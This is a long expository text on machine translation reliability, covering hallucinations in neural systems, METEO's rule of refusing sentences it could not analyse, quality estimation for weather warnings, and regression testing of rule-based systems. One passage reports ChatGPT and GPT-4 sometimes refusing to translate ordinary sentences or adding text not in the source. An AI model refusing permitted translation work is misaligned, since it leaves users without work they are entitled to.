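| Idioms and other fixed expressions | 42 | 7% | 14% | 36% |
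| Subordinate clauses | 36 | 50% | 22% | 58% |
| Objects and complements of verbs | 32 | 44% | 16% | 50% |
| Names and terminology | 25 | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| Function words | 19 | 21% | 5% | 68% |
| Ambiguous words | 17 | 42% | 12% | 35% |
| Compounds and phrasal verbs | 11 | 55% | 27% | 73% |
| All | 777 | 75% | 46% | 73% |

The totals favour Lucy because two thirds of the sentences test verb forms, which its developers had written rules for. On the other sentences, the neural system got about 58% right, Lucy 42% and the phrase-based system 18%. The mix of problems does not match ordinary text, so none of these figures measures general accuracy.

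The spread within each column is a better guide to predictability. Lucy's results range from 7% for idioms to 91% for verb forms, while the neural system's range only from 35% to 80%. A user of Lucy could therefore mark every idiom for checking and mostly trust the verb forms. Knowing the results for each category would help less with the neural system, because its errors were spread more evenly. The contrast is smaller in the other translation direction, where Lucy ranges from 19% to 96% and the neural system from 29% to 86%. Several categories have too few sentences for reliable percentages.

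The outputs also differ in how visible their errors are. One German sentence means "Why did Mr Muschler stop painting?" The verb *aufhören* ("to stop") splits in two, and the part that comes first, *hören*, means "to hear" on its own. Google's phrase-based system produced "Why heard Mr Muschler on with the strike?", which is visibly broken. A research group's neural system mistranslated the same verb but produced a grammatical sentence, "Why did Mr Muschler listen to the rich?" Another German sentence means "I would not have been allowed to read". An open-source phrase-based system left the word *gedurft* ("allowed") in German, while two of the neural systems produced "I wouldn't have read", which drops the idea of permission with no sign that anything is missing.

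Other comparisons found that each method had its own pattern of errors. *Deeper Machine Translation and Evaluation for German* tested rule-based, phrase-based and neural engines built for technical documentation. The engines made a similar number of errors on average, but the types differed. Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2018), in *Neural versus phrase-based MT quality*, found that neural systems were particularly good at reordering verbs and nouns but remained weak on proper nouns. A user could learn a few such tendencies but could not tell from them which sentence would fail, because they apply to whole classes of words.

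### Hallucination in neural systems

Hallucination is the extreme case of a fluent error. If the source sentence has too little influence on the network's choice of words, the network can produce likely text unrelated to it, such as a fluent sentence on another subject or a phrase repeated over and over.

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, introduced the term "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material" and described a way to provoke them. A researcher translates a sentence, makes a small change to it, such as adding one word, and translates it again. If the first translation is acceptable and the second is completely different, the change has caused a hallucination. They found that many common designs of neural system were vulnerable.

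Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for the sentences most at risk of hallucination. They trained ten German-to-English networks on different parts of a collection of 160,000 sentence pairs, and called a sentence memorised if a network translated it well only when it had trained on it. They then put each of 30 common words, one at a time, in front of 100 memorised sentences and 100 random ones. At least one of the added words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but only 1 of the random ones. With a cruder test of memorisation, which counted only exact matches, the figures were 8 memorised sentences and 4 random ones.

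The failures have a pattern, but users cannot see it. Whether a network has memorised a sentence depends on the rest of its training data, and even the researchers had to train ten networks to find out.

Raunak and colleagues also showed that an ordinary quality test can miss the problem. They added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total. In one version, 21 English sentences each appeared 1,000 times, paired with a different German sentence each time. The network's BLEU score on a standard test barely changed, from 33.65 to 33.26. On a separate set of 21 unseen German sentences, it hallucinated 9 times, while a network trained on clean data never did. Eight of the 9 hallucinations were exact copies of training sentences. For example, a German remark about an unpleasant situation became "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory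 like this". The same kind of noise caused only 2 hallucinations in 21 translations from English into German.

These experiments used small networks and deliberately damaged data or input. In ordinary use, on text similar to the training data, earlier studies had reported hallucinations in 0.2% to 2% of translations. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, expected a rate near the bottom of that range for a stronger German-to-English system trained on cleaner data. They translated about 1.3 million sentences, used several automatic methods to pick 3,415 suspicious translations, and had professional translators examine them.

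The translators found 294 hallucinations, 1,073 other errors and 2,048 correct translations. The hallucinations amount to about one in 4,400 of all the sentences, which is a minimum because nobody examined the rest. Of the hallucinations, 208 were fluent and 86 were repetitive. The system translated a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm as "the hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm".

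A rate this low matters little to someone who wants the gist of a web page. But at the Commission's volume, even one failure in 4,400 sentences would produce many failed translations, and users cannot predict which sentences will fail. They can predict only that the risk is higher for text unlike the training data, such as a medical leaflet given to a system trained on legislation.

### Failures of language models

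Large multilingual models made some failures easier to anticipate. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues tested M2M, a family of translation networks for 100 languages, and the spring 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They added spelling mistakes, wrong capitals and extra words to English sentences and had the models translate them into 31 languages. Hallucinations almost disappeared for languages with plenty of translated text. In the M2M family, they were most common for languages with little translated text, so a user could at least identify the risky languages.

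Within a language, failures were still hard to predict. The quality of a model's translation of the original sentence had almost no correlation (between −0.03 and −0.01) with whether a small change to that sentence would cause a hallucination. Model size was also a poor predictor. In Asturian, a language of northern Spain, the largest M2M model hallucinated much more than the smallest.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed in other ways. They sometimes produced text in the wrong language, added text that was not in the source, or returned a refusal, one of which included the words "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese". A reader can usually recognise a refusal or a wrong language at once. Almost all these hallucinations disappeared when the researchers ran the request again, so they are easy to repair once noticed, but the same input can fail one time and succeed the next. A rule-based system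 gives the same wrong translation every time until somebody changes its rules or dictionary.

*Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026) describes another obvious failure in small models that run on a user's own computer. When one model was asked for a whole family of languages at once, its results were poor mainly because it didn't follow the required output format. Software can detect a wrong language or format without judging the translation itself.

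Fluent errors of meaning are harder to catch automatically, even with another language model. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) tested how well language models recognise hallucinated translations. On translations from English into French, the small model Llama 3 8B scored between 0.66 and 0.83 depending only on which of six instructions it was given. From French into English, it scored between 0.53 and 0.73, while a dedicated classifier reached 0.88. These are 2024 models, and the best current ones probably do better. But *M-GATE* (2026), which covers 30 languages, found that models that translate competently are often close to chance at spotting grammatical errors.

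### Checking fluent output

None of these studies measured whether post-editors overlook fluent errors more often than clumsy ones, and the evidence for this common worry is indirect. In the 2022 study by Guerreiro and colleagues, COMET-QE, a leading automatic quality estimator, was good at finding ordinary errors but found fewer than half as many hallucinations as a simple measure of the translation system's own confidence. People may miss different errors than a quality estimator does. The professional translators in that study did identify the hallucinations, but they had the German source beside the English and were looking for errors.

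Most readers of machine translation have only the output. One of the German sentences invited guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view. The system translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The two sentences are unrelated, but someone who reads only the English, in a text about a hotel, has no reason to doubt the translation.

A system that makes fewer errors can still be harder to check if its errors are harder to predict. In an invented example, an older system gets 300 of 1,000 sentences wrong, and 270 of these errors are among 350 sentences with a visible warning sign, such as an untranslated word or an idiom. A newer system gets only 60 wrong, but these are spread evenly through the text with no warning signs. If a post-editor has time to check 350 sentences and corrects every error in them, 30 errors remain in the older system's text and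 39 in the newer one's. If the post-editor misses a third of the newer system's errors in those sentences because they read well, 46 remain. If nobody checks the text, however, the older system leaves 300 errors and the newer one 60.

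## Could a system refuse text outside its domain?

METEO, the rule-based system that translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French, refused every sentence it could not fully analyse and left it to a human translator. The program showed these sentences on a screen, so translators did not have to search the output for them. Statistical and neural systems have no such rule and produce a translation for almost any input. Developers have since added checks that flag doubtful translations, but these checks only estimate which translations are wrong.

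### How METEO worked

The Canadian government must publish its forecasts in both English and French. Before METEO, a translator took each English bulletin off a teletype and had 30 minutes to return it in French. Kittredge's *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* reports that the repetitive work bored translators and led to many errors. Thouin's *The METEO System* (1982) says few stayed longer than six months. One translator suggested that forecasts might suit a machine, and in May 1975 the government gave the job to TAUM, the machine translation group at the University of Montreal. METEO went into service on 25 May 1977 with bulletins from Halifax and Toronto, and covered the whole country from June 1978.

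The program ran on the weather service's main computer and used about 15 minutes of processor time a day. Each bulletin went through these stages:

1. The program reads the code at the head of the message and selects the types it can translate, such as regional and marine forecasts. Ice warnings and general summaries of the weather go straight to translators.
2. It separates the heading, the title, the list of places and the forecasts, and treats each title or sentence as one unit.
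3. It expands abbreviations and looks up idioms, place names and ordinary words. It also converts dates, times and temperatures, so that "4.30 PM" becomes "16H30".
4. It groups the words into expressions of time, expressions of place and noun phrases, then tries to build a standard structure around a weather condition.
5. It rejects any unit that it has analysed only in part.
6. For the other units, it puts the French words in order, makes the adjectives agree and applies some rules of style.
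7. It reassembles the bulletin and sends it to a translator's terminal, where the translator fills in the rejected sentences.

The system rejected any sentence that contained even one unknown word, an ambiguous construction, or a construction its grammar did not cover. It then passed the whole English sentence to the translator, without a partial translation or a list of possible translations. Kittredge attributes the reliability of the output to this policy.

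According to Kittredge, bad punctuation or formatting caused most of METEO's rejections. Unknown words, many of them presumably typing errors, caused a substantial share, and unusual grammar was the rarest cause. Most rejections therefore had nothing to do with the subject of the sentence, and METEO rejected many ordinary forecasts that a person would have understood at once. This was tolerable because forecast sentences are short and a translator was on duty anyway.

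Thouin gives figures for the daily workload of the government's weather translation section:

| | Words a day |
|---|---|
| Total to translate | 18,000 |
| Types of text that METEO did not take | about 7,000 |
| Submitted to METEO | about 11,000 |
| Translated by METEO without help (80%) | about 8,800 |
| Refused by METEO | about 2,200 |

METEO thus translated 8,800 of the 18,000 words (49%), and people translated the rest. Kittredge puts METEO's load at 30,000 words a day, but Macklovitch's (1984) account of the government's Translation Bureau also gives a little over 11,000. The government could extend its French forecasts across Canada without hiring more translators. All but one of the section's translators had by then stayed at least two or three years.

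### The limits of refusal

METEO's rule caught sentences that the program could not analyse, but not those it analysed wrongly. Translators only spot-checked the accepted sentences, and Thouin thought it unwise to give up human control in this way. One of the improvements Thouin most wanted was to let translators reread and correct what METEO had "successfully" translated.

A later check confirmed that accepted sentences needed some revision. In 1985 the Translation Bureau compared 1,257 sentences from METEO's successor, METEO 2, with the final revised versions. *From the Real World to Real Words* (Langlais, Leplus and colleagues, 2005) reports that 11% of the sentences differed, excluding changes caused by typing errors or omissions in the English. Some of the changes may have been matters of taste.

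Thouin also wrote that the grammar had reached "some kind of ceiling". It was no longer worth adding rules for rare cases or for mistakes in the English, so the share of refusals was unlikely to fall much further.

The first METEO began in 1977. John Chandioux, who had worked on it at TAUM, rewrote it for a microcomputer as METEO 2, which took over between 1982 and 1984, depending on the account. Chandioux's system served until 30 September 2001, when a competitor's program replaced it after an open tender. Leplus, Langlais and Lapalme (2004) nevertheless wrote in *Weather report translation using a translation memory* that the rule-based system had been in operation for more than 20 years, and Langlais and colleagues still described METEO as in daily use in 2005. They may have treated the replacement as the same system.

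### Why few texts suit a METEO

METEO could distinguish acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones because Canadian forecasts are written in a sublanguage, a restricted form of a language that people in one trade use for one kind of text. A sublanguage has a small vocabulary and its own grammar, which can break the rules of the wider language. Forecasts, for example, leave out the tensed verb that English sentences normally need, as in "Rain today ending late this afternoon".

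According to Kittredge, almost every forecast sentence belonged to one of five types, such as wind speeds or highest and lowest temperatures. The most complicated type followed the pattern

(weather condition) (change in the condition) (place) (time),

where only the first part is compulsory. Each type also had a known set of words around which the sentence could be built, such as "rain", "sunny" or "cloudiness" for weather conditions. With so few patterns, linguists could write down nearly everything a forecaster was likely to say. A sentence outside the patterns was then probably a mistake or something unusual.

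The unusual sentences could be important. When the weather turned dangerous, forecasters dropped the telegraphic style and wrote full sentences. Kittredge quotes a bulletin from Winnipeg advising people nearby to "be on the lookout for these severe weather conditions". METEO's grammar recognised no sentence with a tensed verb, so a person translated the warning. Such sentences made up less than 1% of a typical text, and Kittredge thought that rules for them would make the program much larger without guaranteeing good translations.

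The weather service already had rules for writing bulletins, so METEO's developers did not have to impose these restrictions, unlike the developers of Caterpillar's controlled English. Thouin believed that stricter rules designed for the machine would have been a mistake.

TAUM next tried aircraft maintenance manuals, which seemed to offer a much larger market. The manuals for one aircraft contained 90 million words, and the four qualified translators would have needed well over ten years to translate them. But the manuals used tens of thousands of terms, and a linguist could spend several months coding a thousand of them. The manuals also contained long noun phrases like "wing fold logic tree diagram", where the program had to work out which noun modified which.

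In an independent test on new manuals about hydraulic systems, the AVIATION program accepted somewhat more than half of the sentences and headings. Revisers needed at least twice as long to correct its output as to correct a human first draft. Including revision, machine translation cost more than 18 cents a word and human translation cost 14.5 cents, not counting the cost of developing the system. AVIATION could refuse text it could not analyse, but it refused too much, and the text it accepted was expensive to correct. Refusal was practical for METEO because weather forecasts used a tiny grammar and came in a large, steady volume.

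### The Commission's 50% rule

The European Commission's SYSTRAN could not use METEO's rule, because almost any Commission document might contain a word missing from the dictionary. It used a much weaker test, leaving a sentence untranslated only if more than half of its words were unknown.

The developers meant this rule to catch sentences in the wrong language. Wheeler explains that by 1984 the dictionaries were large enough that a sentence with so many unknown words could not be in a language the system covered. A French sentence about an unfamiliar subject would normally pass, since most of its words would still be common.

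Even as a language test, the rule was fragile. The English title about osmosis quoted earlier has eleven words, and six of them (*four*, *simple*, *but*, *for*, *or* and *water*) also exist in French, so at most five were unknown, or 45%. The program would have translated the title on its own. In the original text, however, the title was followed by a surname and a place name, "Wheeler, Cranfield". If the date after them does not count as a word, these two names bring the count to seven unknown words out of thirteen, or 54%, and the program would have left the sentence untranslated.

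### Why a statistical system always answers

A rule-based analysis fails when a sentence does not fit the grammar. A statistical system ranks possible translations, so it has a top candidate even when all of them are bad. Developers also make sure there is always something to rank. They give a small probability to word sequences missing from the language model's training data, and they usually let the system copy unknown words unchanged into the translation.

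The noisy-channel formula omits P(f), the probability of the source sentence, because it does not affect the choice between candidate translations. But P(f) is the one term that could have been used to test whether a sentence belonged to the system's domain. For a system trained on weather bulletins, it would be relatively high for "Rain today" and extremely low for a sentence from a contract. The test would still be imperfect, since long sentences and rare words also lower the probability.

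Neural systems have a similar gap. At each step the network gives every word piece a raw score *s*, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / (exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(n))).

The probabilities the network assigns to word pieces always add up to 1. If there were only three word pieces, with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the first would get a probability of about 87%. It would get the same probability with scores of −5, −7 and −9, because only the differences between scores matter. The network cannot output "none of these" unless its developers add that option and train the network to use it.

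On unfamiliar text the probabilities may be more evenly spread, and a developer can use this as a warning sign. But a network can also give a wrong translation a high probability. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) showed how badly neural systems could do outside their training domain. Koehn and Knowles trained separate German-to-English systems on five kinds of text: law, medicine, computing, the Koran and film subtitles. They then tested each system on all five. The table gives some of the BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

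| Trained on | Tested on | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Law | 31.1 | 34.4 |
| Law | Medicine | 12.1 | 18.2 |
| Medicine | Medicine | 39.4 | 43.5 |
| Medicine | Law | 3.9 | 10.2 |

Both kinds of system lost most of their quality on unfamiliar text, and in most combinations the neural one lost more. They also failed differently. For the German subtitle *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), the phrase-based system trained on law produced "In order to implement dich Schaue", leaving two German words untranslated. The neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is good English in the style of its training text.

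These systems had narrow training data. Large language models are trained on text from almost every subject field, so fewer texts fall outside their domain. This broader training reduces the need to refuse text in many fields, but it does not give the models a way to do so.

### Rebuilding METEO from its translations

Langlais and colleagues tested whether learned methods could do METEO's job. They had no access to METEO itself, so they trained their systems on about 4.2 million English-French sentence pairs from forecasts published in 2002 and 2003. If METEO was indeed replaced in 2001, most of this French came from the competitor's program and its revisers. They tested the systems on about 36,000 later sentences.

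The system had three components. The first was a translation memory, a store of past sentences with their translations. It worked well because the same sentences recur so often in forecasts. In a separate set used for tuning, 87% of the sentences already occurred in the training data, if names of days, names of months and telephone numbers are treated as interchangeable. The second component was a phrase-based statistical engine. The third was a small neural network, the rescorer, which took up to ten translations from the engine and estimated the probability that each was correct.

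The error rates below count every sentence that differs in any way from the published translation.

| System | Sentences that differ |
|---|---|
| Translation memory alone | 23.4% |
| Statistical engine alone | 32.0% |
| Statistical engine with rescorer | 25.0% |
| Memory for known sentences, rescored engine for new ones | 20.8% |

The best combination was still worse than the 11% measured for METEO 2 in 1985, though the two tests used different texts. In an informal check of a random sample, people accepted 77% of the translations that did not match. If that sample is representative, about 5% of all the sentences were wrong.

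METEO's operators had required that at least 80% of submitted sentences need no human correction. The combination nearly met this standard, with 79.2%. But when METEO refused a sentence, a translator knew it needed work. The new system gave good and bad translations in the same form, so somebody would have had to read all of them to find the bad ones.

The errors were much more common in new sentences. Among test sentences that did not occur in the training data, 64.5% of the rescored engine's translations differed from the published ones. A sentence's absence from the memory is a usable warning sign because it is easy to check. A cautious operator could have published translations from the memory and sent every other sentence to a human translator. On the tuning data, people would have handled about 13% of the sentences. About 7% of the sentences found in the memory also had translations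 that differed from the published version, but Langlais and colleagues considered these translations good.

### Canada's weather warnings

The rule-based system, METEO, had never been able to handle weather alerts, and Environment Canada, the department responsible for the forecasts, suggested them to the Montreal researchers as the next task. Langlais, Gandrabur and colleagues (2005) made a first attempt in *The Long-Term Forecast for Weather Bulletin Translation*. In *Designing a machine translation system for Canadian weather warnings*, Gotti, Langlais and Lapalme (2013) then described a full statistical system that translated warnings between English and French in both directions. They ran four manual evaluations as well as the usual automatic ones, and found that information from outside the weather domain was useful, whereas METEO's developers had made their system reliable by keeping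 such material out.

A machine translation tool that Canada used in 2023 shows what can happen when a system with a narrow domain cannot refuse text outside it. Environment Canada's *Request for Information regarding the provision of Artificial Intelligence Models for Translation* (2024) states that the tool had been trained only on the team's earlier bulletins and alerts. The document prints some of the tool's translations of September 2023 statements about Hurricane Lee beside the translators' corrected versions.

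| English | Machine translation | What the French means |
|---|---|---|
| "hurricane Lee" | *l'ouragan vents* | "the hurricane winds" |
| "These bands are notoriously difficult to predict" (of rain) | *Ces bandes de neige sont très difficiles à prévoir* | "These bands of snow are very difficult to predict" |
| "This timing and location will likely change" | *En ce moment se changera probablement en pluie* | "At this moment will probably change to rain" |
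| "indirectly related to the hurricane" | *directement liée à l'ouragan* | "directly linked to the hurricane" |

The snow and the change to rain probably come from the training data, where bands are often bands of snow and changes are often changes to rain. The tool's output stayed within its domain because it translated unfamiliar sentences as familiar weather, and in the last row it reversed the meaning. Other errors were easier to see, because the misspelt English words "intermitently" and "exand" stayed in the French text. METEO would have refused all these sentences because they contain tensed verbs.

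The same tool did much better on an ordinary snowfall warning, which needed only light editing. A user could therefore expect more trouble with a warning about a rare hurricane than with one about snow in Saskatchewan.

Canada dealt with the problem by having people revise every machine translation. In March 2025, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Translating Mother Nature*, nine translators covered the service day and night, usually with one person on duty. Tornado warnings had to be ready in under two minutes. On 24 December 2022 the team handled 440 reports with more than 33,000 words, or about 11,000 for each translator's shift, which is about as many as the first METEO received in a whole day.

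Environment Canada wants a faster process. In a 2024 request, it asked suppliers about ways to detect unknown words and unusual phrasing and to "identify suspicious texts for validation". METEO had rejected sentences for much the same reasons. The department's new request, *Demonstration of a Generative AI Translation Tool Specialized in Meteorological Jargon*, closed on 29 May 2026. In it, the department asks for a system that completes each translation "WITHOUT human intervention". Neither request is a call for bids or commits Canada to buying anything.

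### The US National Weather Service

The US National Weather Service has used both approaches. In 1996 it needed forecasts in French and English for the Atlanta Olympics, and Chandioux's company built it a dedicated system. Chandioux and Grimaila (1996) presented this system as proof of their made-to-measure approach in *"Specialized" Machine Translation*. In 2021 the agency started a programme based on learned systems. It first tested a Google product, then chose LILT, a translation company whose neural system adapts to its users' corrections.

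*From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-month pilot with forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, who had decades of experience translating weather texts. The system drafted a Spanish translation of a hurricane bulletin and revised the rest of a sentence whenever a forecaster changed a word. A second person reviewed the result. The system stored approved translations in a memory and, if exactly the same English sentence came up again, inserted the approved Spanish instead of generating a new translation. Forecasters could then concentrate on the sentences without a match. The time to translate a public advisory on a tropical cyclone fell from 45–60 minutes to 5–7 minutes in 2023.

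This arrangement restored much of what METEO had offered. The program separated known sentences from new ones by a test that anyone could understand, and people handled the new ones. It also covered a failure that METEO's refusals did not prevent, because a person had read every stored translation at least once.

But the programme also aims to automate translation fully for offices that have no bilingual staff, where nobody on site can check a new sentence. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that a translation now takes about one minute.

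*Weather Safety* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of the agency's forecast offices were taking part in the project in December 2025, with translations into five languages. The agency had not documented measurable performance goals. The auditors recommended a new plan with such goals, and the agency agreed. Without a target for accuracy, it is hard to decide how doubtful a translation must be before a person should review it.

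The programme has since grown to 31 offices that issue warnings in up to 12 languages, according to *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026).

### Estimating quality instead of refusing

Quality estimation automatically predicts how good a translation is without using a human reference translation. An operator can use these predictions to make the system abstain when quality is likely to be poor. The system publishes a translation if its predicted quality is above a threshold, and otherwise withholds it or sends it to a person. A higher threshold lets fewer errors through but also holds back more good translations.

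The rescorer of 2005 could have worked this way, since it estimated the probability that a translation was correct, but Langlais and colleagues used it only to choose among candidates. It was also less accurate on new sentences, where an operator would need it most. They suspected the training labels were the cause, because examples were marked only "correct" or "wrong". Most translations of new sentences were "wrong", so the labels did little to distinguish slight errors from serious ones.

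The US programme instead uses a second AI system, which has had no training on the agency's texts, to translate every translation back into English. Software then compares the result with the original and flags differences in meaning. This would probably have caught the error about snow and the missing name "Lee" in the Canadian examples. According to Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues, the results go to a dashboard that shows which languages and types of text need more training. They do not describe any step that holds back a flagged warning. Used this way, the check can improve later translations, but it does not stop a bad one from reaching the public.

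Back-translation also misses some problems. The forecasters in San Juan used to translate "thunderstorm" as *tronada*. When the agency asked staff of other backgrounds, it found that Cubans and Mexicans, for instance, did not recognise the word, and it changed the term to *tormenta* or *tormenta eléctrica*. A back-translation of *tronada* would probably have given "thunderstorm" and so would not have revealed the problem. Back-translation can also make a good translation look wrong if the second system mistranslates it.

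Automatic scores can also miss an obvious failure. In the 2026 case described earlier, Kanojia and colleagues had selected translations by such scores, and about 4.4% of those selected were in the wrong language. A threshold on the same scores might well have let many of them through. The separate language check they added was closer to METEO's method, because it tested one definite property and rejected any translation that failed it.

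An operator can add more checks of this kind, such as software that compares the numbers in a warning with those in the translation, confirms that the storm's name is still there, or looks for an exact match in a memory of approved sentences. These checks don't depend on a model's estimate of its own quality, and a translator can predict what they will catch. They cannot detect other errors of meaning, such as "directly" for "indirectly", in a sentence that nobody has approved.

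The memory check would also send most free-form warnings to a person, because forecasters write them for the occasion. Langlais and colleagues expected less repetition in alerts than in routine forecasts. A system that refuses unfamiliar text is therefore hardest to automate fully for warnings, where speed matters most. A tornado warning may arrive too late if a translator has to handle it first, and Canada can meet its two-minute limit only because a translator is on duty at all hours.

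## Could one error be corrected without causing others?

In a rule-based system, staff could correct the translation of one word and put the correction into use within a day. The correction could still make the translations of other sentences worse, so developers built tests to catch these errors before users saw them. Corrections to the European Commission's statistical system took months to take effect, and in a neural network it is hard to correct one error without affecting other translations.

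The value of a correction depends on how precisely people can aim it, how soon it takes effect and what else it changes. These can conflict. For example, a program that replaces a wrong word in finished translations takes effect at once, but it also replaces the word where it was right. A regression is a sentence that was correct before a change and wrong after it.

### Dictionary entries at the Commission

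According to Petrits and colleagues, users of the Commission's rule-based system could send comments from its web page to a help desk, which passed remarks about terms and phrasing to the developers for the next dictionary update, within 24 hours if necessary. If a user wanted a translation that would be wrong for others, coders put it in a separate dictionary that applied only to that user's texts. There were 17 of these dictionaries in 2001.

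Coders also decided how widely an entry in the main dictionary applied. The French word *puits* usually means "well", but in mining it means "shaft". Wheeler explains that coders at first had to list the grammatical relations between *puits* and *mine* that called for "shaft", and even dozens of entries missed some cases. A later function let them write a single entry that gave "shaft" if *mine* appeared anywhere in the sentence. Since *mine* can also mean a pen refill, the entry would mistranslate a sentence about a refill that fell down a well. Wheeler considered such sentences too rare to matter.

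A broad entry corrects more sentences but risks causing more new errors. The "bowl of flight" error described earlier came from an equally broad condition on the verb "to eat". Coders could at least see the condition and narrow it.

### Test and production versions

Changing the programs was riskier than changing the dictionary, because each stage of the analysis used the results of earlier stages. According to Wheeler, one developer's work on a program could cause "a puzzling deterioration" in a colleague's work on a later stage. When only developers used the system, they could resolve such problems with a few phone calls.

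Translators who had to correct the output were less tolerant. One week the system translated *il va de soi* correctly as "It goes without saying", and the next week as "He is going from itself", because a developer had been experimenting with the routine for idioms.

This is why the Commission separated the translators' fixed production version from the developers' test version in 1981. From time to time, the linguists in charge made the test version the new production version.

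The split gave developers time to find regressions, though it did not prevent them. It also delayed program corrections until the next upgrade. The daily updates that Petrits and colleagues describe applied only to the dictionaries.

### Measuring the damage

The US Air Force had used its Russian-to-English version of SYSTRAN since July 1970. In five years, the system's developers doubled the number of routines for words with more than one part of speech and added about 30,000 dictionary entries. Readers often said the translations were getting better, but post-editors suspected that some things no longer worked.

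*Quality Control Procedures in Modification of the Air Force Russian-English MT System* (Bostad, 1982) describes a 1978 program, called a comparator, that was used to test this suspicion. It translated the same texts with two versions of the system and printed only the sentences whose translations differed. Reviewers judged whether each change was for better or worse. Over several months, they consistently found about seven improvements for every three degradations.

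*SYSTRAN* (Wilks, 1992) describes another evaluation of the system, which Wilks carried out for the Air Force in 1979–80, partly to find out whether work on one kind of text helped or harmed the translation of others. Developers had changed the dictionaries and programs to suit scientific texts, and the test compared translations of social and political texts before and after the changes.

Bostad reports a net improvement of 20% on the social and political texts, although about 30% of the changed sentences got worse. If both percentages have the same base, which Bostad does not state, half of the changed sentences improved, 30% got worse and 20% did neither. An earlier study by the research institute Battelle found a carry-over of 40% from dictionary work to related technical fields. Most of the side effects in both studies were therefore useful, since a correction made for one text also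 improved others, but nobody could predict where the harmful ones would appear.

The Air Force then aimed for little or no degradation and made changes more slowly. Three or four people reviewed each proposed dictionary entry, and a card recorded every later change to it. Changing the most important entries required a password.

For each routine, the developers kept a permanent collection of 15 to 125 test sentences, including some the routine should change and others it should leave alone. The developers worked on no more than five to seven general grammatical problems in each three-month cycle. Before accepting a new version, the Air Force ran the comparator on about 30,000 random sentences.

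An update typically changed only 1–3% of sentences, so the comparator would print 300 to 900 of the 30,000, few enough for people to read. Bostad calls the results of these procedures satisfactory but gives no new ratio of improvements to degradations.

### Eight improvements for each degradation

SYSTRAN later sold a similar tool to companies that added their own terms. *SYSTRAN Review Manager*, by Costa and Panissod, describes how the tool retranslated a company's texts after a dictionary change and highlighted the differences, which a reviewer then checked for regressions. Reviewers could mark about 150 sentences or other short units an hour as correct or incorrect. At that speed, the 300 to 900 sentences from an Air Force comparison would take two to six hours, though comparing two translations is probably slower than rating one.

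*Statistical Post-Editing on SYSTRAN's Rule-Based Translation System* (Dugast, Senellart and Koehn, 2007) states that nobody could guarantee zero regressions when changing linguistic rules. By 2007 SYSTRAN therefore accepted a correction if it produced at least eight improvements for each degradation. The company also tried adding a statistical layer on top of its rules, but the layer failed this standard.

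The eight-to-one standard was stricter than the Air Force's early results of seven to three. Of the sentences that became better or worse, about 11% are worse at eight to one, compared with 30% at seven to three. But the ratio does not measure how serious the changes are, so eight better prepositions could outweigh one sentence whose meaning was reversed.

Correcting a rule-based system therefore always had side effects. The system's main advantage was that most corrections changed few sentences, so people could read the changes and undo a bad correction.

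### Waiting for the next statistical engine

Translators who used MT@EC, the Commission's statistical system, complained that they had to make the same mechanical corrections over and over. In April 2012 the developers asked the language departments to list these errors. Foti reports that they received 58, including extra spaces around quotation marks and damaged Lithuanian and Latvian letters.

The biggest complaint was probably about Portuguese, which had recently had a spelling reform. The word for "action", for instance, changed from *acção* to *ação*. The Commission had trained the system on translations going back eight years or more, so it produced both spellings. A statistical system treats the two as unrelated words and usually produces the one that is more common in the training texts.

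The developers wrote scripts that modernised the Portuguese texts before training. This correction was well targeted because it removed the cause of the error for every word the scripts covered. In a rule-based system, developers would have had to change every affected dictionary entry, although a script could have helped there too.

The disadvantage was the delay, because developers had to train new engines on the corrected texts before translators saw any benefit. In November 2012, seven months after the survey, 35 of the 58 corrections were due in engines planned for the end of the year. About a dozen more were to follow in the next generation.

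Some of the remaining reports concerned grammatical cases or odd turns of phrase, which Foti considered outside the scope of the survey. Translators often suggested grammar rules to fix these problems, but a system of phrase pairs and probabilities could not incorporate them. Developers could delete a bad phrase pair, but the system might then assemble the same wrong translation from shorter pairs. An attempt to make the system use official EU terms lowered its BLEU score.

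New engines also changed many translations that nobody had complained about. Most of these changes were probably improvements. When the Commission added another year of translations to the training data, BLEU scores rose for every language pair, by 0.98% to 4.25%.

To look for problems that BLEU had missed, the developers showed translators the old and new engines' versions of a sentence in random order and asked which was better. They found no serious faults and put the new engines into service. They chose not to ask for details of typical errors, because this would have taken a lot of work and they had no plans to correct such errors at the time. Developers can use translators' preferences to judge which engine is better overall, but they cannot easily use them to correct errors.

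### Error reports from the Slovene translators

The Commission's neural system, eTranslation, reached the Slovene translators in April 2018. In a survey that November, all 43 who answered preferred it to the statistical system. The department also asked them to report striking or repeated errors. *Multidimensional assessment of the eTranslation output for English–Slovene* (Arnejšek and Unk, 2020) sorts these reports and looks for explanations.

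| English | Slovene output | Meaning of the output | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "swings" (in statistics) | *gugalnice* | playground swings | Wrong sense of the word |
| "skill" | *ubijanje* | "killing" | Confusion with a similar-looking word |
| "Christchurch" (the city) | *božična cerkev* | "Christmas church" | The system translated a name |
| "audiovisual" | *avdiovizulani* | "audiovisual", misspelt | One misspelling in the training data |
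| "hosting" (in computing) | *počitek* | "rest" | Unknown |

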